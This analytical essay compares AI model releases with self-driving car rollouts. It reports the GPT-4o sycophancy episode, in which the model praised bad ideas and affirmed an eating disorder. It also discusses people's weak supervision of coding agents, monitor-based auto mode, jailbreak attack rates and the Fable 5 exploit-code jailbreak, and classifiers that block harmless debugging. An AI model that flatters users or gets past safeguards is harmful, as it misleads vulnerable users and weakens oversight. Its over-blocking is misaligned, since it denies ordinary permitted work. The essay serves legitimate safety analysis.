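The update went through four kinds of checks before release:

- Standard tests of things like math, programming and conversation looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy.
- Safety tests looked mainly for help that the model might give to malicious users. Flattery does its damage to users who mean no harm.
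- OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. They seemed to like it.
- Experts talked with the model at length. Some of them said that it felt slightly off.

OpenAI's trial with users was close to the random sample that Tesla could have used for its beta, but it failed because OpenAI measured whether people liked the model. Flattery is partly a way of getting people to like you, so such a test will tend to favor the flattering version. Adding more users would not have corrected this bias, and would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong result.

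OpenAI had good numbers for the update, but a few experts were uneasy about it. OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Users soon reported that ChatGPT praised virtually any idea, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) adds that it supported delusions and destructive plans. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, which ChatGPT supplied.

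By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it reduced the problem by changing the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Most users therefore had the update for about four days. Waymo took 56 days to repair its school bus fault in every car, but the comparison is harsh because restoring an old version is much easier than repairing a new one.

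Users who recognized ChatGPT's flattery exposed it, and some of them went looking for it, but it could do the most harm to users who believed it. Someone whose grandiose plan ChatGPT has called brilliant has no reason to complain, just as a Tesla driver may never learn that glare has blinded the car's cameras. Complaints revealed the flattery but couldn't show how much harm it did, and no one seems to have measured that since.

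OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and promising that problems with a model's behavior could block a release, even when the numbers looked good. It also planned to let volunteers test some models early. These sensible changes make its process more like a readiness review.

OpenAI did not need half a billion people to discover that the model was sycophantic. It had been discussing the risk for some time, and a researcher could have tested for it in an afternoon by showing the model some bad business plans. OpenAI did learn from real use how many people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it says was much less common a year earlier. That was important to know, but the company could have learned it from conversations with the older version.

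### Do people check what agents do?

When an agent asks permission before acting, its user is better placed to supervise than a Tesla driver is, because the action waits for an answer and the user doesn't have to react within a second. Human supervision should therefore be more likely to work here than elsewhere.

Users who are asked to approve a coding agent's commands mostly don't catch the dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests. Most of the commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them too, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on programming tasks in a test environment. At some point in each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic had changed only the text of the request, so approving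 it did not run that command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

Testers also got worse as a session went on. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Many users don't see the permission requests. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule approving commands in advance, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of an Anthropic study from February 2026, new users let the agent approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and very experienced users did so in more than 40%.

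The drivers in the Munich simulator are the closest comparison. Of the 22 who had seen only flawless drives, most reacted late or not at all when the system failed, but just two hit the barricade. 910 of Anthropic's 1,053 testers approved the dangerous command. The percentages can't be compared directly, because a barricade is easy to recognize while a line of code takes some effort to read, and the testers were not risking their own files. Still, both groups had seen a long run of harmless events, which seems to have affected them in much the same way.

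Nobody has published a comparable figure for Tesla's customers, and it would be hard to get one safely. A software company can test whether people are paying attention by showing them a fake dangerous command, but Tesla can't run a similar test by making a customer's car swerve toward a truck.

The same study suggests how to supervise better. When Claude presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time. People apparently think about a decision when it is rare and seems important. Experienced users approve fewer actions individually than beginners do, but they interrupt the agent more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5%. They may be watching the direction of the work instead of each step, which is probably a better use of their attention.

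Anthropic concluded, much as Google had in 2012, that people are poor supervisors of software that usually works, but it responded by automating the supervision. In August 2026 it made "auto mode" the default for most of Claude Code's subscribers. A second program now checks each action and blocks those that seem destructive or irreversible, or that affect things outside the user's environment. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Of the 943 commands that either the tester or the program stopped, the program missed only six, so adding a human would hardly have helped.

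Suppose an agent attempts 100 actions a day, and one in 10,000 is dangerous. A dangerous action would get through about every 116 days with human approval and about every 900 days with auto mode. But that advantage would vanish if people responded by letting the agent do eight times as much, and Anthropic promotes auto mode partly because it lets the agent work alone for longer.

Anthropic sells the product and had a reason to want this result, though the difference is too large for a modest bias to explain. Its evidence from real work is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so this comparison has the same weakness as Tesla's comparison of FSD with manual driving. Anthropic still advises people to review risky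 changes to important systems themselves.

### What people have learned from cars

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who advised NHTSA, was among the first to apply the history of driverless cars to language models. In *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023), she argued that automation replaces drivers' errors with programmers' errors, which are hard to predict. She added that companies have to keep maintaining these systems as the world changes, and that a fleet can cause problems a single car wouldn't, such as blocking traffic by stopping in the road.

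The flattering update fits this well. It was a human error in designing a training signal, and it reached every user. But Cummings also argued that a system that estimates probabilities can't replace judgment under uncertainty, which now looks too pessimistic about cars. Waymo's software estimates probabilities, and it has far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same streets, so it makes up for any lack of judgment, at least within its operating domain.

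Phil Koopman and the law professor William Widen argued in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that a car with a low crash rate can still be unacceptable if it shifts risk onto vulnerable people or drives in a way that would be negligent for a human. By this standard, giving millions of other people good advice wouldn't excuse a chat assistant for encouraging a teenager's suicidal thoughts.

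That seems a good reason to fix the fault and compensate the victim, but less clearly a reason to block a release. If a model helps ten people in crisis for each one it harms, withholding it harms the ten, as in the RAND argument. But nobody knows the actual ratio, or even whether models help more people in crisis than they harm.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, draw a more optimistic lesson from self-driving cars. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI spreads slowly where mistakes have serious consequences, because a company has to gain real-world experience and can expand only as its system becomes reliable. If they are right, other dangerous uses of AI will tend to develop at something like Waymo's pace, and society will have time to respond.

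Coding agents have spread much faster than that. Anthropic found that the share of projects showing coding-agent activity on GitHub, where programmers store and share code, had more than doubled since late 2025. Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with it. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that their argument doesn't apply because most programming mistakes are easy to undo. A broken web page is easy to fix, but the same agents can also delete a company's database. Waymo's slow pace came partly from regulators and partly from its own fear of killing someone, and a company that sells a general tool may face neither pressure over any particular use.

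*AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024) argues that it often makes no sense to ask whether a model is safe by itself. A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a user advertising a product from one trying to steal a password. This weakens the comparison with cars.

### Tasks without a map

Waymo can keep its cars off freeways because it knows where the freeways are. Language model developers have no comparable map of conversations, and a user can move from tax law to a breakup in a single sentence. Developers have to set limits with classifiers, programs that estimate whether a request falls into a forbidden category, and these block some acceptable requests and allow some forbidden ones.

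Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes cybersecurity classifiers that the company deliberately set to block any request that doesn't look clearly safe, including many that are probably harmless. This margin makes dangerous requests less likely to get through, but it sometimes blocks questions from programmers doing ordinary debugging. Waymo makes a similar tradeoff when it keeps its cars off a road that they could probably handle.

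The variety of tasks also makes exposure hard to count. A mile is an imperfect unit, but a mile on a Phoenix street resembles other miles on Phoenix streets. A million harmless conversations about recipes are almost no evidence of how a model will talk to someone with an eating disorder. Calculations about rare events in driving also assume that future miles will resemble past ones. Language model users can change how they use a model even if the developer changes nothing, as they did when they began to bring ChatGPT their personal problems.

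### Users who want it to fail

Unlike the hazards a car meets on the road, people who want help with a cyberattack study the model and keep trying until they find a jailbreak, a way of prompting it that gets past the safeguards.

Failure rates in ordinary use are misleading when people deliberately attack a model's safeguards. Suppose a particular kind of prompt defeats the safeguards once in 10,000 attempts. Someone who wrote such prompts by accident ten times a day would need almost three years, on average, to get a harmful answer. An attacker could use a script to make 30,000 attempts, with a 95% chance of success. The attacker could then publish the method, and the failure rate for everyone else would quickly rise.

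Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make it identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. On June 12, after learning of this, the US government restricted foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities, so it switched both models off for everyone. It trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also caused more false alarms, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

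The episode shows that a company can withdraw even its best model within hours. The withdrawal may not have been necessary, however. Anthropic tested several weaker models, and all of them could write the same demonstration, so the jailbreak apparently gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but it named the models, so others can repeat the test.

Part of the difficulty was that there was no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak, whereas crash investigators can distinguish a dented bumper from a death. Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much they add to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use and how easily people can find them. If such a scale had been in use, the Amazon finding would presumably have scored low on the first criterion, and the government might have responded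 differently.

Deliberate misuse is also the best argument for limiting access to selected people. Unlike a ladder in the road, which a car company learns about by encountering it, an attacker can benefit from the release. If a model can find weaknesses in software, giving it to defenders first lets them repair some of those weaknesses before attackers have the same tool.

### Harm without a wreck

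A crash leaves damaged cars and often a police report, but a language model's wrong answer about a medicine may lead to harm days later, and the doctors who treat the patient may never learn where the idea came from. AI companies can search conversations for problems, and Anthropic by default keeps those with Fable for 30 days for this purpose. But a conversation usually ends before its consequences begin, so even a complete record usually won't include them.

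The missing benchmark is an even bigger problem for judging whether a release does more good than harm. Waymo can compare its cars with human drivers in the same city. A chat assistant that gives medical advice might replace a doctor, a search engine, a worried friend or no advice at all, and it could be much worse than the doctor but much better than the friend. Unless we know how often it replaces each of these, we can't do even the rough calculation for ChatGPT that we could do for FSD.

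Comparing a model with people is possible for narrower tasks. In Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, people and the program judged the same commands. A company could do something similar for medical questions by having doctors grade answers from the model and from other doctors without knowing which was which. The company would still have to find out how people act on the answers, but it would know much more than it does from counting satisfied users.

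### One model everywhere

Human drivers make different mistakes, so a bad driver in Phoenix doesn't make drivers in Austin worse. Seven Waymos drove into the same construction zone because they ran the same software. The GPT-4o update spread a single fault on a much larger scale, changing how ChatGPT talked to people around the world within about a day.

The same property makes repairs fast, at least when the developer runs the model on its own servers, and it weakens the case for releasing to everyone at once. Tesla's strongest argument is that rare failures take an enormous number of miles to find, but 1% of a product's 500 million weekly users is already 5 million people. If a fault seriously affects one user in a million each day, a release to that 1% would produce about five cases a day, and a full release would produce 500. Five cases a day are enough to investigate if somebody notices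 them.

A developer with enough users can have most of Tesla's advantage in exposure while releasing almost as gradually as Waymo. To do so, it has to hold the release at 1% of users for long enough and look for harm as well as satisfaction. OpenAI ran a small trial in April 2025 but drew the wrong conclusion from it, then completed the rollout to all users in about a day.
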